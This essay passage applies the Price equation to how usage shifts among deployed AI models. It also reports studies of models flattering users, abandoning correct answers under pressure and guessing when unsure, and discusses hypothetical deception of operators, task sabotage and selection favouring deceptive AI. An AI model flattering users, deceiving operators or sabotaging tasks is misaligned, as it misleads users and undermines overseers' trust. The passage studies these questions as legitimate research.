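The two kinds of figures describe different populations. DeepSeek led on OpenRouter in October, but in mid-2026 it had about 4% of visits to chatbot websites. In its *AI Model Rankings* (2026), OpenRouter warns that its data don't represent the whole market and leave out what customers buy directly from a developer. Counts of web visits leave out use through phone apps and by software that calls a model automatically. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an article by the OECD's AI team, counts unique visitors instead of visits, which gives less weight to people who return many times a day.

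The effective number also depends on what counts as one model. The ten most-used versions on OpenRouter in that October ranking were equivalent to 6.6 equally used ones. The top two were both releases of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and counting them as one model lowers the number to 4.3.

The gap between 2.5 and 6.1 matters less for selection than it might seem. By the formula above, 2.5 equal services would keep 60% of the variance among models, and 6.1 equal developers would keep 84%.

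The models on Hugging Face are far less diverse than their number suggests. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) arranges the 1.86 million models into family trees that link each adapted model to its parent. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026), which uses a dataset of about the same size, counts 3.02 million such links. Some of the adapted models are just compressed copies that store the parent's weights less precisely and may behave almost exactly like the parent.

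*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* also finds consistent directions of change within these families. Licences become more permissive, multilingual models give way to English-only ones, and model documentation gets shorter. These trends come from people making new versions, so they are cases of mutation. They also concern how uploaders label and document their models, which may have little to do with how the models treat users.

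### Shared mistakes

Even models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random picks among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rates were 42% and 13%.

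Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when their designs differed. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no announced connection between them.

Random picking is an undemanding comparison, because a tempting wrong answer will attract many models and many people. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, offers a human comparison. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

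9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The nine models therefore provided about as much information as two independent voters. Kohli's corresponding figure for human annotators on the same task was 5.8, so people also share mistakes, but much less.

Selection is less sensitive to correlation than voting is, so it effectively has more than two models to choose from. For example, the trait might be whether a model gets a particular question wrong. If all the models have similar error rates, a correlation of 0.39 between their errors leaves this trait with 61% of the average variance it would have if the errors were independent.

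The results on individual questions are similar. Of 1,000 questions, there were 290 that all nine models got right and 51 that all nine got wrong. A shift in use among the nine therefore could not change how often users get a correct answer on about a third of the questions. On the other two thirds, at least one model was right and at least one was wrong.

Overall accuracy varied much less. The nine error rates ranged from 28.2% to 35.6%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points. Models with similar overall scores can therefore differ greatly in which questions they get wrong. Under the speed limit above, selection could change the average error rate on this test by at most about 0.4 points per period.

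In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied a case closer to the example of agreement with false claims. They gave 15 open-weight models from five families the same set of claims and measured how often pairs of models accepted the same false claim. For most comparisons they used probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true.

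With one type of probe, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within a family (9.8%). With another type of probe, that share was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within a family (8.4%).

Differences in accuracy help to explain this. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, 4% of false claims will be accepted by both. A correlation of 0.26 between their errors raises this to 8.2%, but if each model accepted only 10%, the same correlation would give 3.3%. Across pairs of models and sets of claims, the measured share accepted by both ranged from 0.5% to 29%. The developer's name is therefore a poor guide to whether switching models will change how often a user's mistakes go uncorrected.

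### Similar answers to open questions

Many requests, such as one for a poem or a slogan, have no single correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 such requests and collected 50 responses per request from each model. They used software that converts each response into a list of numbers and scores the similarity of two lists. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

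Asked for a motto for a social media page about wealth and self-help, two Qwen models wrote exactly the same sentence. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

But Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that unrelated requests are a poor baseline. Two different slogans for the same phone case will score as similar simply because both are slogans for a phone case. When they compared responses that answered the same request but expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of pairs still scored above 0.8, the original study's threshold for convergence. Pairs in the original study exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, so sharing a request doesn't explain all of the similarity. Neither study compared the models with people who had answered the same requests.

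Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses. The effective number of metaphors was 6.2, but it fell to 1.9 when they excluded responses that offered several metaphors to choose from. They calculated this number using a formula based on entropy, which gives rare types somewhat more weight than the sum of squares does. (For shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, it gives 3.6 instead of 3.3.)

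Most of the menus came from five of the 15 models. The models shared a favourite metaphor but differed in whether they gave the user a choice, so a shift in which models people use could change how often users get one. Schaeffer's group also made responses more varied by changing only the prompt, which means some of the sameness depends on configuration.

A high similarity score doesn't rule out a large difference in a particular trait. Two replies to a false claim can be identical except for the word "not", so that one accepts the claim and the other rejects it.

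It is uncertain why the models resemble each other, because companies keep the details of training private. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may draw on shared sources of data, or that text written by other models may have entered the training data. Distillation would also make models more alike. In Kim and colleagues' three datasets, known characteristics such as company and accuracy explained between a third and three fifths of the variation in how far models' errors agree. Undisclosed links between models might explain part of the rest.

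### Differences in guessing and sycophancy

Leading models differ most clearly in what they do when they don't know an answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a test that originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). In the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a model's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers it gives as a percentage of all the questions it fails to answer correctly. A model can lower this rate by admitting that it doesn't know.

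Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Effort, the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers, is part of the configuration and can change the rate. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Carbon at only 4% on medium effort.

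This rate differs from the chance of getting a wrong answer. A model that knows 79% of the answers and guesses on 59% of the rest is wrong on 12% of all questions. A model that knows only 40% but guesses on just 20% of the rest is also wrong on 12%. Selection between these two models has no variation to act on if the trait is the chance of a wrong answer, but a lot if the trait is the rate of guessing.

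Models also differ in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models whether everyday choices, such as cleaning up after pets, are good or bad. They asked each question 30 times and kept the topics on which a model gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time. Then, in a new conversation, they said they preferred the opposite view and asked again.

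Gemini 3 Flash reversed its verdict 5.3% of the time, while Mistral 7B did so 55.7% of the time. All eight closed models, which customers can use but not download, had rates of 17.5% or less, and seven of the nine open models had higher rates. Reversals averaged 39% for education and 7% for the environment, so a model's overall rate depends on what its users ask about.

How models compare can also depend on the user's language. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure from the user. A Llama model did so in 47% to 73% of cases, depending on the language and the test, and a GPT model averaged 21% to 23%. A Qwen model did so mostly in English. In Japanese, its rate on one test was 10%, below the GPT model's average.

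Another way to measure sycophancy suggests models are more alike. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 requests for advice to 102 models from 17 companies. In each request, the user already leaned towards one choice. Another AI model counted the arguments for and against that choice in each reply. All 102 models gave more arguments for the user's choice than against it, and newer models were no more one-sided than those from 2024.

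A shift in use among those 102 models could therefore make advice more or less one-sided, but it couldn't make the average reply neutral, because none of the models was neutral. The scoring method may understate the differences, because it counted a reply as balanced if it contained no arguments either way, and this happened in about a quarter of cases.

*Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) compared 18 models on reasoning, sycophancy, personality and sensitivity to rewording, and likewise found that they were similar in some ways and different in others. No single number for the diversity of AI models could summarise results like these.

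### Weighting the differences by use

None of these comparisons weights its results by how much people use each model. Combining the results with usage figures gives only rough illustrations, but they show how much the weights matter.

If all of October's visits to the three most popular chatbot websites had gone to models with the guessing rates above (59% for ChatGPT, 11% for Gemini and 50% for Claude), the average weighted by visits would be 45% and the standard deviation 21 percentage points. With growth as uneven as in the three-model example, selection could move that average by up to about three points per period. Real visitors often get cheaper models at lower effort settings, and some of those models can search the web, so the true variance could be much larger or smaller.

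The same calculation gives a very different result for reversed verdicts. The study of verdicts found average reversal rates of 40% for Mistral's models, 35% for Qwen's, 30% for Google's open Gemma models, 12% for GPT and 11% for Gemini. The standard deviation is about 12 points if the five families count equally, but only half a point if we include just ChatGPT and Gemini and weight them by visits. With that weighting, selection could hardly change how often chatbots reverse their verdicts to please a user.

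The most sycophantic models in the study belong to families with few users on consumer chatbot sites. A formula that uses only the effective number assumes that a trait is unrelated to popularity, so it would have wrongly predicted a standard deviation of about nine points for these two services.

Test results also go out of date quickly. None of the 17 models in that study was among OpenRouter's ten most-used versions in late October 2026, although one of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, had ranked first in mid-September. A figure weighted by current use would need tests of the versions people use now.

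Serious misconduct, such as deceiving an operator or sabotaging a task, is even harder to assess. It may be very rare in ordinary use, and a test designed to provoke it measures the rate only in the test situation. The variance will also look tiny in percentage points. Suppose one model deceives its operator once in a million tasks and another does so ten times in a million. If both are used equally, the average is 5.5 per million. If all use moved to the second model, the average would nearly double but would still be only 0.001%.

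For rare harms, the standard deviation is therefore more informative as a fraction of the average. In this example it is 4.5 per million, or 82% of the average, so selection could raise the average by up to 13% in one period with the same uneven growth. In the guessing illustration above, the standard deviation is 46% of the average. A harm can be too rare to show up in a test of a thousand tasks and still vary enough between models for selection to matter.

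In the study of verdicts on choices about values, about 95% of the combinations of model and topic passed the checks for a firm and stable verdict, even though the researchers had chosen topics on which people can reasonably disagree. But a model can be consistent without differing from other models. If every model firmly approves of the same choices, selection can't change the average verdict. If half of them firmly approve and half firmly disapprove, the variance is as large as it can be for a yes-or-no question. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to compare the models' verdicts topic by topic and weight each model by how often people ask it for that kind of advice.

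## Whether deployment favours particular traits

Selection changes the average level of a trait only if use grows faster in models with more of it or in those with less. Few customers choose a model by how it handles false claims or requests for help with hacking, so traits like these may spread or decline as a side effect of choices made for other reasons.

### What buyers choose by

According to the OECD, the number of active text models rose from 22 in January 2024 to 453 in April 2026, and their users face a trade-off between performance and price. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) measured what buyers do in practice by combining public figures from OpenRouter with Microsoft's records of which models firms used through its cloud service, Azure. Both sources cover software that calls a model automatically, not people typing into a chat app.

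Price affects how much a model is used, but the effect is hard to isolate because better models usually cost more. The researchers therefore compared companies that host the same open model at different prices. They estimate that a host that cuts its price by 10% processes about 12% more tokens, and one that takes 10% longer to start answering processes about 1% fewer. OpenRouter's software often picks the host, partly by price, so some of the effect comes from the software rather than from customers.

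This is the cleanest estimate in the study, but it provides little evidence about selection among models because the hosts run the same weights. A shift from one host to another does not change the model's behaviour.

Buyers also want capability, but they often don't choose the most capable model. In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7 on an index of test results, but about 90% of OpenRouter's tokens came from models that scored 0.6 or less. The models used for programming had an average score of 0.51, compared with 0.32 for translation. A trait linked to high capability might therefore spread among models used for programming but not among those used for translation.

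There is little evidence that buyers reward reliability. Mistakes in legal work can be expensive, yet buyers on OpenRouter paid an average of $0.16 per million input tokens for it, slightly less than for translation and much less than the $1.40 they paid for search engine optimisation, which helps web pages rank higher.

A better sign is that closed models kept most of the market in 2025 even though open models with the same test scores cost 87% less. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the tests may miss differences in quality, or that customers may worry about open models' reputation, privacy or support. If customers did have those worries, some were paying more for a model they trusted. But open models had about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025, and by Tunguz's count they had over two thirds by mid-2026. Either the extra trust was temporary or many buyers were unwilling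 to keep paying for it.

Contracts and habit also affect which models firms use. In the Azure data, just over half of firms used a single model in a given month, and most of the others relied on one model for more than 90% of their use. When such a firm switches, nearly all its use moves at once. During the study, Azure sold OpenAI's models but not Anthropic's, while Amazon's and Google's clouds sold Anthropic's. A firm that already kept its data on Azure might have chosen an OpenAI model for that reason alone.

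### How a trait spreads along with another

Selection for capability can also spread correlated traits. If buyers care only about capability, but more capable models also tend to be more willing to help with hacking, then that willingness rises as use shifts to those models.

The Price equation gives the size of the effect. Write y for capability and z for willingness to help with hacking, and let b be the effect of capability on growth. With exact copies, the averages change by:

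Δȳ = b Var(y)/w̄ and Δz̄ = b Cov(y, z)/w̄

Let σ stand for a trait's standard deviation and r for the correlation between the two traits, with each model weighted by its use. Dividing each change by the trait's own standard deviation gives:

Δz̄/σ_z = r × Δȳ/σ_y

If average capability rises by half a standard deviation, and capability has a correlation of 0.4 with willingness to help with hacking, average willingness rises by a fifth of a standard deviation.

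A trait can even spread when buyers dislike it. Suppose a model that is one standard deviation more capable than another, but otherwise the same, has a growth factor higher by 20% of the average. A model that is one standard deviation more sycophantic, but otherwise the same, has a growth factor lower by 5% of the average. If the correlation between the two traits is 0.5, sycophancy changes by:

−0.05 + 0.5 × 0.20 = +0.05 standard deviations

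Buyers in this example prefer models that are less sycophantic, but they care more about capability, and capable models are often sycophantic. Sycophancy would decline if the correlation between the two traits were below 0.25.

A trait may correlate positively or negatively with capability, depending on which models exist. In the tests of reversed verdicts, closed models gave way to users less often than most open ones, so a shift towards closed models for their capability would probably have reduced that kind of sycophancy. Skill at hacking more plausibly rises with capability, because a model that can find faults in software can use that skill for defence or attack.

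### Changes of default

A single business decision can also produce a covariance by accident. Suppose models F and G each handle 100 million false claims a day, and F agrees with 10% of them and G with 30%. An app that sends 40 million of these claims to F makes G its default instead because G's developer offers a discount. Some users change the setting back, so a tenth of the app's claims stay with F and 36 million move to G. F's growth factor is then 0.64 and G's is 1.36, and the average rate of agreement rises from 20% to 23.6%.

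Nobody in this example wanted a more agreeable model. If the app had started with G and F's developer had offered the discount, the average would have fallen to 16.4%. Price's definition of selection excludes changes that are only randomly related to a trait, so it wouldn't count the change in agreement here as selection. But the covariance is as large as if users had chosen G for its agreeableness, and users get the same answers in either case.

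With many independent decisions, such accidents mostly cancel out. If 100 small apps each moved 0.36 million claims in a random direction, the typical net change in the average would be about 0.4 percentage points instead of 3.6. The accidents cancel out less when a few phone makers, cloud companies and popular apps set the defaults.

xAI's coding model Grok Code Fast 1 shows how quickly distribution can change shares. It came out in late August 2025 and gained a very large share of OpenRouter's tokens within a week. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to partnerships with coding apps and subsidised prices, including free access in an app called Roo Code. Use of the other leading models continued on its earlier trend, so Grok mostly added to the total. Its rivals lost share all the same, as model A did in the three-model example.

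Grok's arrival as a new model was a mutation, but its later growth was selection. Free access attracts users whatever a model's other traits are. Grok's growth moved the average level of care among models towards its own, whether that was higher or lower.

### Whether people prefer agreement

Of the traits that users might reward, researchers have tested sycophancy most directly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot endorsed the actions of half the participants and disapproved of the actions of the rest.

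People who had talked to the endorsing chatbot said they were more likely to use it again for similar questions, rating their likelihood about 0.6 points (13%) higher on a seven-point scale. They also trusted the chatbot more and thought its answers were better. These were stated preferences, and the researchers didn't observe whether anyone used the chatbot again.

Another of the experiments helps separate the effects of agreement and friendliness, which the Price equation can't do with only three models. The researchers gave 804 people an imaginary conflict and a written reply. They varied whether the reply endorsed the person's actions and, separately, whether its tone was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. In this setting, endorsement again made people more willing to return, but tone had no significant effect.

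In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people each had a short conversation about a personal situation with each of three chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, without knowing which was which. When asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected if they had picked at random.

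People who chose the sycophantic chatbot tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Sycophancy could therefore spread because users prefer to feel understood. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite their earlier finding that training a model to be warm can make it less accurate and more sycophantic. A developer who wants only a warmer model may also get a more sycophantic one.

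All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o. The sycophantic one had its own system prompt, the challenging one had a hidden exchange asking it to point out flaws, and the neutral one used a second step that removed validating language. Because these were three configurations of one model, use could shift towards more agreeable configurations even when a company offers a single set of weights, if it lets customers choose a personality.

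Conlon and Schwardmann found the opposite preference. Besides comparing 102 models, they ran an experiment in which 1,510 people each made ten decisions, such as how much money to give a stranger or how to invest some savings. Before most decisions, people discussed their choice with a chatbot for about three minutes. In the ordinary version of the chatbot, 62% of the arguments favoured what the user was already inclined to do, compared with 77% in a more sycophantic version.

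After each conversation, participants chose whether to use the same chatbot or a different one in a later conversation. The researchers told them that one of these choices would take effect for 1% of participants. People were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the more sycophantic version again, though the evidence for this difference was weak. They also found it slightly less useful and less enjoyable. The choice is a firmer measure than a rating because it could have consequences, but it concerns only one later conversation, not months of use.

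The results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies made different comparisons. In Cheng's experiments, the chatbot that people liked less told them they were in the wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary version already took the user's side, and the two researchers suggest that existing models may be close to the level of agreement users like best. If so, users would move away from both the bluntest and the most flattering models. This would be stabilising selection, and the average level of agreement might not change.

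But none of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants tried a chatbot that was less agreeable than usual. About three quarters of the 102 models the researchers compared were less sycophantic than the ordinary version of the participants' chatbot. If people like that version's level of sycophancy best, selection could still raise the average somewhat. The subject may also matter, since someone who wants comfort after a quarrel may welcome agreement more than someone who has to invest money.

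Of these studies, a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closest to measuring repeat use. They assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it about personal problems. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family, while those with the neutral one still preferred friends and family more clearly.

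About 16% of those with a chatbot dropped out, with no significant difference between the styles. This is only weak evidence that agreement doesn't keep users. The researchers paid people to take part and gave them a $10 bonus for completing all twelve conversations, so even those who disliked their chatbot had a reason to stay.

Even a small difference in repeat use can matter over time. Suppose 60% of one chatbot's users return each month and 58.5% of another's do, and neither gains new users. The second chatbot's user numbers then fall by 2.5% a month relative to the first's, which halves the ratio between them in about 27 months. An experiment that measures a single choice can't show whether a difference of this size would persist or users would get tired of the more agreeable chatbot.

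In business use, one person often chooses the model and others talk to it. A manager may pick a customer service chatbot because it is cheap, and the customers get that chatbot however readily it agrees with them. These experiments measured what individual users want, so their results apply best to consumer apps, where people choose for themselves.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. So many users objected that the company soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Many of those who objected missed the model's warm manner, which critics had called sycophantic. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

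The protest shows that some people cared strongly about GPT-4o's manner, but not how common that preference was. The 0.1% figure measures actual use but understates demand, because free users couldn't select GPT-4o and paying users had to pick it from a menu. Although the preference was strong enough to start a protest, it had little effect on the model's deployment share once the company had changed the default.

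When people didn't know which model they were using, they preferred the newer one. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, half the conversations used GPT-4o and half used GPT-5.2. Participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely to ask for the same chatbot again after talking to GPT-5.2, a much larger difference than the one between the two levels of sycophancy. But three-minute conversations about money can't show the attachment someone forms over months of daily use.

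Users also disagree about ChatGPT's sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, a 2026 analysis of users' posts on the subject, describes some who complained that ChatGPT's praise was meaningless because it would validate any position, and others who valued it as easily available emotional support. Such posts don't show which group accounts for more use.

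### When a judge selects the training data

Preferences can also affect a model before its release. Cheng and colleagues point out that developers train models for immediate user satisfaction, and think this has probably already made models more sycophantic. This training produces new weights, so it is mutation rather than selection among exact copies. But it often includes a selection step, in which a judge picks the better answers and the developer trains the model on them.

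In 2026 a researcher used two small open models to measure how such a loop changes a trait. Some versions initially favoured risky gambles, and others tended to write insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt and a judge, usually another model, kept two. The researcher then trained the model on those answers and measured the trait again on prompts not used in training.

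The judge's effect on a trait can be estimated by multiplying the trait's standard deviation among the six answers by its correlation with the judge's preferences. If the standard deviation is 0.3 and the correlation is 0.5, the kept answers should score about 0.15 higher on the trait than the average of all six. Over 367 rounds, this product accounted for 80% of the variation in the actual differences.

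The prediction has the same form as the selection term, because a covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations:

Δz̄ = correlation × σ_z × σ_w/w̄

For models A, B and C, the correlation between growth and agreement is almost 1, so the average rate of agreement moves by about 16% of its standard deviation in one period. The judge's selection was much stronger. If the trait follows a bell curve, the best two of six answers average about 0.95 standard deviations above the mean, so a judge who chooses only by the trait shifts it about six times as far in one round as the three-model market does in one period.

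Measurements from the first round also helped to predict the trait's final value. On a scale from 0 to 1, the forecasts were wrong by 0.12 on average, compared with 0.43 for a forecast of no change. The trait moved most in the early rounds and then levelled off. In one run where the answers had become too alike for selection to have much effect, adding answers from the original model restored the spread, and the trait began to move again. In another, a judge that always favoured the least risky answers reversed a rise in risk-taking.

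The experiments tested selection and retraining together. The judge chose among a model's answers, not among whole models, and the weights changed after every round. Testing deployment with exact copies would require several unchanged models and customers who can move between them. Forecasts failed in the loop because the correlation with the judge's preferences drifted as training changed the answers, and because some runs that differed only in their random numbers went in opposite directions. Customers' preferences could also drift as they get used to the models on offer.

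### The objection that people do the selecting

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but doubt that it will favour selfish or power-hungry systems, because people do the breeding. Biologists usually define domesticated animals as those whose reproduction people control. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding.

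Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. The result depends on what the breeders want. Under domestication, breeders determine the covariance in the Price equation, which can be positive or negative for a dangerous trait.

Boudry and Friederich argue that competition need not favour dangerous traits. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety and partly because of regulation. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures at the airline and contributed to its bankruptcy.

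The comparison works best for harms that customers can see. A plane crash makes the news, but a user may never find out that a chatbot has agreed with a mistake. Participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues often called sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest", and buyers who see sycophancy that way can't penalise it.

Darwin placed "unconscious selection", in which people favour some animals without intending to change the breed, between deliberate breeding and natural selection. Similarly, a firm that picks the cheapest capable model deliberately chooses it for price and capability, but also selects its sycophancy without intending to.

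Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that the comparison with domestication assumes too much central control. Boudry quotes their argument at length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. Even if AI companies select for docility, platforms may select for engagement or the ability to evade filters, and adversaries may select for skill at attack. People can also copy and modify open models cheaply, so users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Müller and colleagues think this kind of selection resembles ecology more than husbandry.

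Boudry replies that selection by many breeders is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced the old varieties of crops and dogs without any central plan, and often without intending to. Boudry also argues that AI systems are less likely to all converge on one dangerous type when breeders want different things. If a platform picks a model because it keeps people hooked, the harm comes from human intentions, as it does when tobacco companies design addictive cigarettes.

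A numerical example shows how both sides can have a point. Suppose employers account for 70% of AI use and companion apps for 30%, and these proportions stay constant. Employers move to less sycophantic models, and the average rate of agreement with false claims in their part of the market falls by 2 percentage points. Companion apps move to more sycophantic ones, and the rate in theirs rises by 5 points. The overall average changes by:

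0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × 5 = +0.1 points

Overall average sycophancy hardly changes because some breeders select for more of it and others for less, as Boudry would expect. But people who use companion apps get a considerably more sycophantic product, which is the kind of later selection that worries Müller and colleagues.

The two sides also disagree about whether selecting AI for intelligence makes it harder to control. Müller and colleagues argue that breeders chose animals for traits such as fur or milk, which don't affect how easy the animals are to control, whereas buyers choose AI for cognitive ability, and greater ability could weaken people's control over it. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control.

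The dispute is partly about whether more capable models are also harder to control. If they are, selecting for capability makes the models in use harder to control on average. Chess programs have become better at one task without becoming harder to control, but they are weaker evidence about models that write software, use other programs and talk to the people who supervise them.

Boudry and Friederich also consider whether an AI system could understand how people select it and deceive them by hiding its selfish aims. They reply that this assumes the system is already selfish. They argue that to count as Darwinian, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

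Selection within a fixed set of models can favour a trait regardless of how it arose, even if it didn't develop gradually. If training happens to produce one deceptive model, and its deception wins customers, that model can gain share in the next period, much as deception helps AIs gain computing power in Harris's model.

Boudry thinks that deception currently reduces a model's fitness, because companies respond by retraining their models and selecting against it in later releases. He also cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition is driving companies towards better-aligned models, which behave more as people intend. OpenAI did withdraw an update in 2025 that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. But retraining can remove only the faults that developers detect. It also changes the weights, so with a fixed set of models a company can only withdraw a model, direct customers to a different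 one, or change the model's configuration.

Neither side denies that people's choices change which models are common. Boudry and Friederich write that human intentions make "no difference at all" to whether the process counts as selection. They disagree with Hendrycks about whether this selection favours selfishness, and with Müller and colleagues about how close AI is to escaping human control. Their argument doesn't imply that each model's share of deployment stays constant or that the average behaviour of the models in use can't change.

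Müller's group and Boudry both support strict controls on AI systems that copy themselves without human supervision, and Boudry thinks such systems should probably be illegal. These controls could prevent blind selection among runaway programs, but they wouldn't affect an app developer who changes the default model to save money.

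## Selection compared with new releases

In the three-model example, model C needs five periods to win more than half of the market. Real AI companies release new models every few weeks and shut old ones down after a year or two. Selection among existing models may therefore hardly matter, because companies replace them before it has gone very far. How much it matters depends on how much new models change the average compared with selection.

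### Adding new models to the equation

The ordinary Price equation can't handle a new model. Its use in the previous period was zero, and dividing by zero doesn't give a growth factor. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Generalization of the Price Equation for Evolutionary Change*, derived a version that allows for newcomers, such as animals that migrate into a population. Frank gives a simpler form. With exact copying, and with p for the newcomers' share of use at the end of the period, it becomes:

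Δz̄ = (1 − p) × Cov(w, z)/w̄ + p × (newcomers' average − old average)

Suppose A, B and C grow at the same rates relative to one another as before, but new models that agree with 5% of false claims account for 20% of all use. Frank's formula gives 0.8 × 0.0186 = +0.015 for selection and 0.2 × (0.05 − 0.19) = −0.028 for entry. The average rate of agreement therefore falls by 0.013, from 0.190 to about 0.177.

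The same total can be split differently. Selection alone would have raised the average among A, B and C to 0.209. If we compare the newcomers with that figure instead of the old average, selection contributes +0.019, which is the change that would have occurred without entry. Adding the newcomers contributes 0.2 × (0.05 − 0.209) = −0.032. *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit* (Melitz and Polanec, 2015) recommends this kind of split for studies of firms.

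That interpretation assumes that the newcomers take usage from the old models in proportion to each model's share. If they take it all from C, C's share shrinks, and the average among the three old models falls to 0.161 instead of rising to 0.209. The selection term is then −0.029, though it would have been +0.019 without the newcomers. An analyst who sees only the usage figures can't tell how usage would have shifted among the old models if no new ones had been released.

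In the original example, entry outweighs selection because the newcomers agree with far fewer false claims than the old models do. If they agreed with 15% of false claims, the average would still rise, by 0.7 percentage points. They would have to agree with fewer than about 12% to lower it. If they agreed with 20.9%, matching the old models' new average, entry would contribute nothing even if they took 90% of use. The effect of entry therefore depends on how the new models differ from the old ones as well as on how quickly they replace them.

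### Withdrawals

The ordinary equation covers a withdrawal by giving the withdrawn model a growth factor of zero. Withdrawing a widely used model is about the strongest selection possible in a single period. If A's developer withdraws it and A's users divide between B and C in proportion to those models' use, B has 54.5% of the market and C has 45.5%. The average rate of agreement rises from 0.190 to 0.291, more than five times the rise without the withdrawal. If C is withdrawn instead, the average falls to 0.142.

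Some methods count withdrawals separately. Andersen and Holm add an exit effect to the Price equation as a counterpart to the entry effect. By Melitz and Polanec's method, A's exit contributes 0.090 of the 0.101 rise, and the shift between B and C contributes the other 0.011.

Exit and entry effects can be large even when little has changed. Suppose A's developer replaces it with a new version that also agrees with 10% of false claims, and all of A's users move to that version. The average ends at 0.209, the same as if A had stayed. But if the new version counts as a newcomer, the exit effect is +0.090 and the entry effect is −0.082.

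### How long models last

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the company's current and retired Claude models. Judging by the dates in their names, the five models from 2025 that Anthropic had retired by early December 2026 lasted 12 to 14 months. Two older ones, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku, lasted 22 and 25 months. Of the Claude models released before 2026, only Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were still available on Anthropic's own platforms, and Opus 4.5 was due for retirement in January 2027.

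At this pace, a model that starts at 1% of use with a 10% monthly advantage would probably disappear long before it reached half of use, which would take 48 months. But customers can still choose among many existing models at any one time, because each model is available alongside its rivals and successors. Anthropic listed 16 active models in early December. Five were versions of Opus released about eight weeks apart between February and September, and the company planned to keep each for at least a year.

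Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and recommends a replacement. After the retirement date, requests to the old model fail. The company says it retires models to make room for new ones, so new releases are partly the cause of retirements. A retired model can remain available for a while on Amazon's and Google's clouds, which set their own retirement dates for the versions they manage. Anthropic says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it has committed to preserving model weights and hopes to make past models publicly available again someday.

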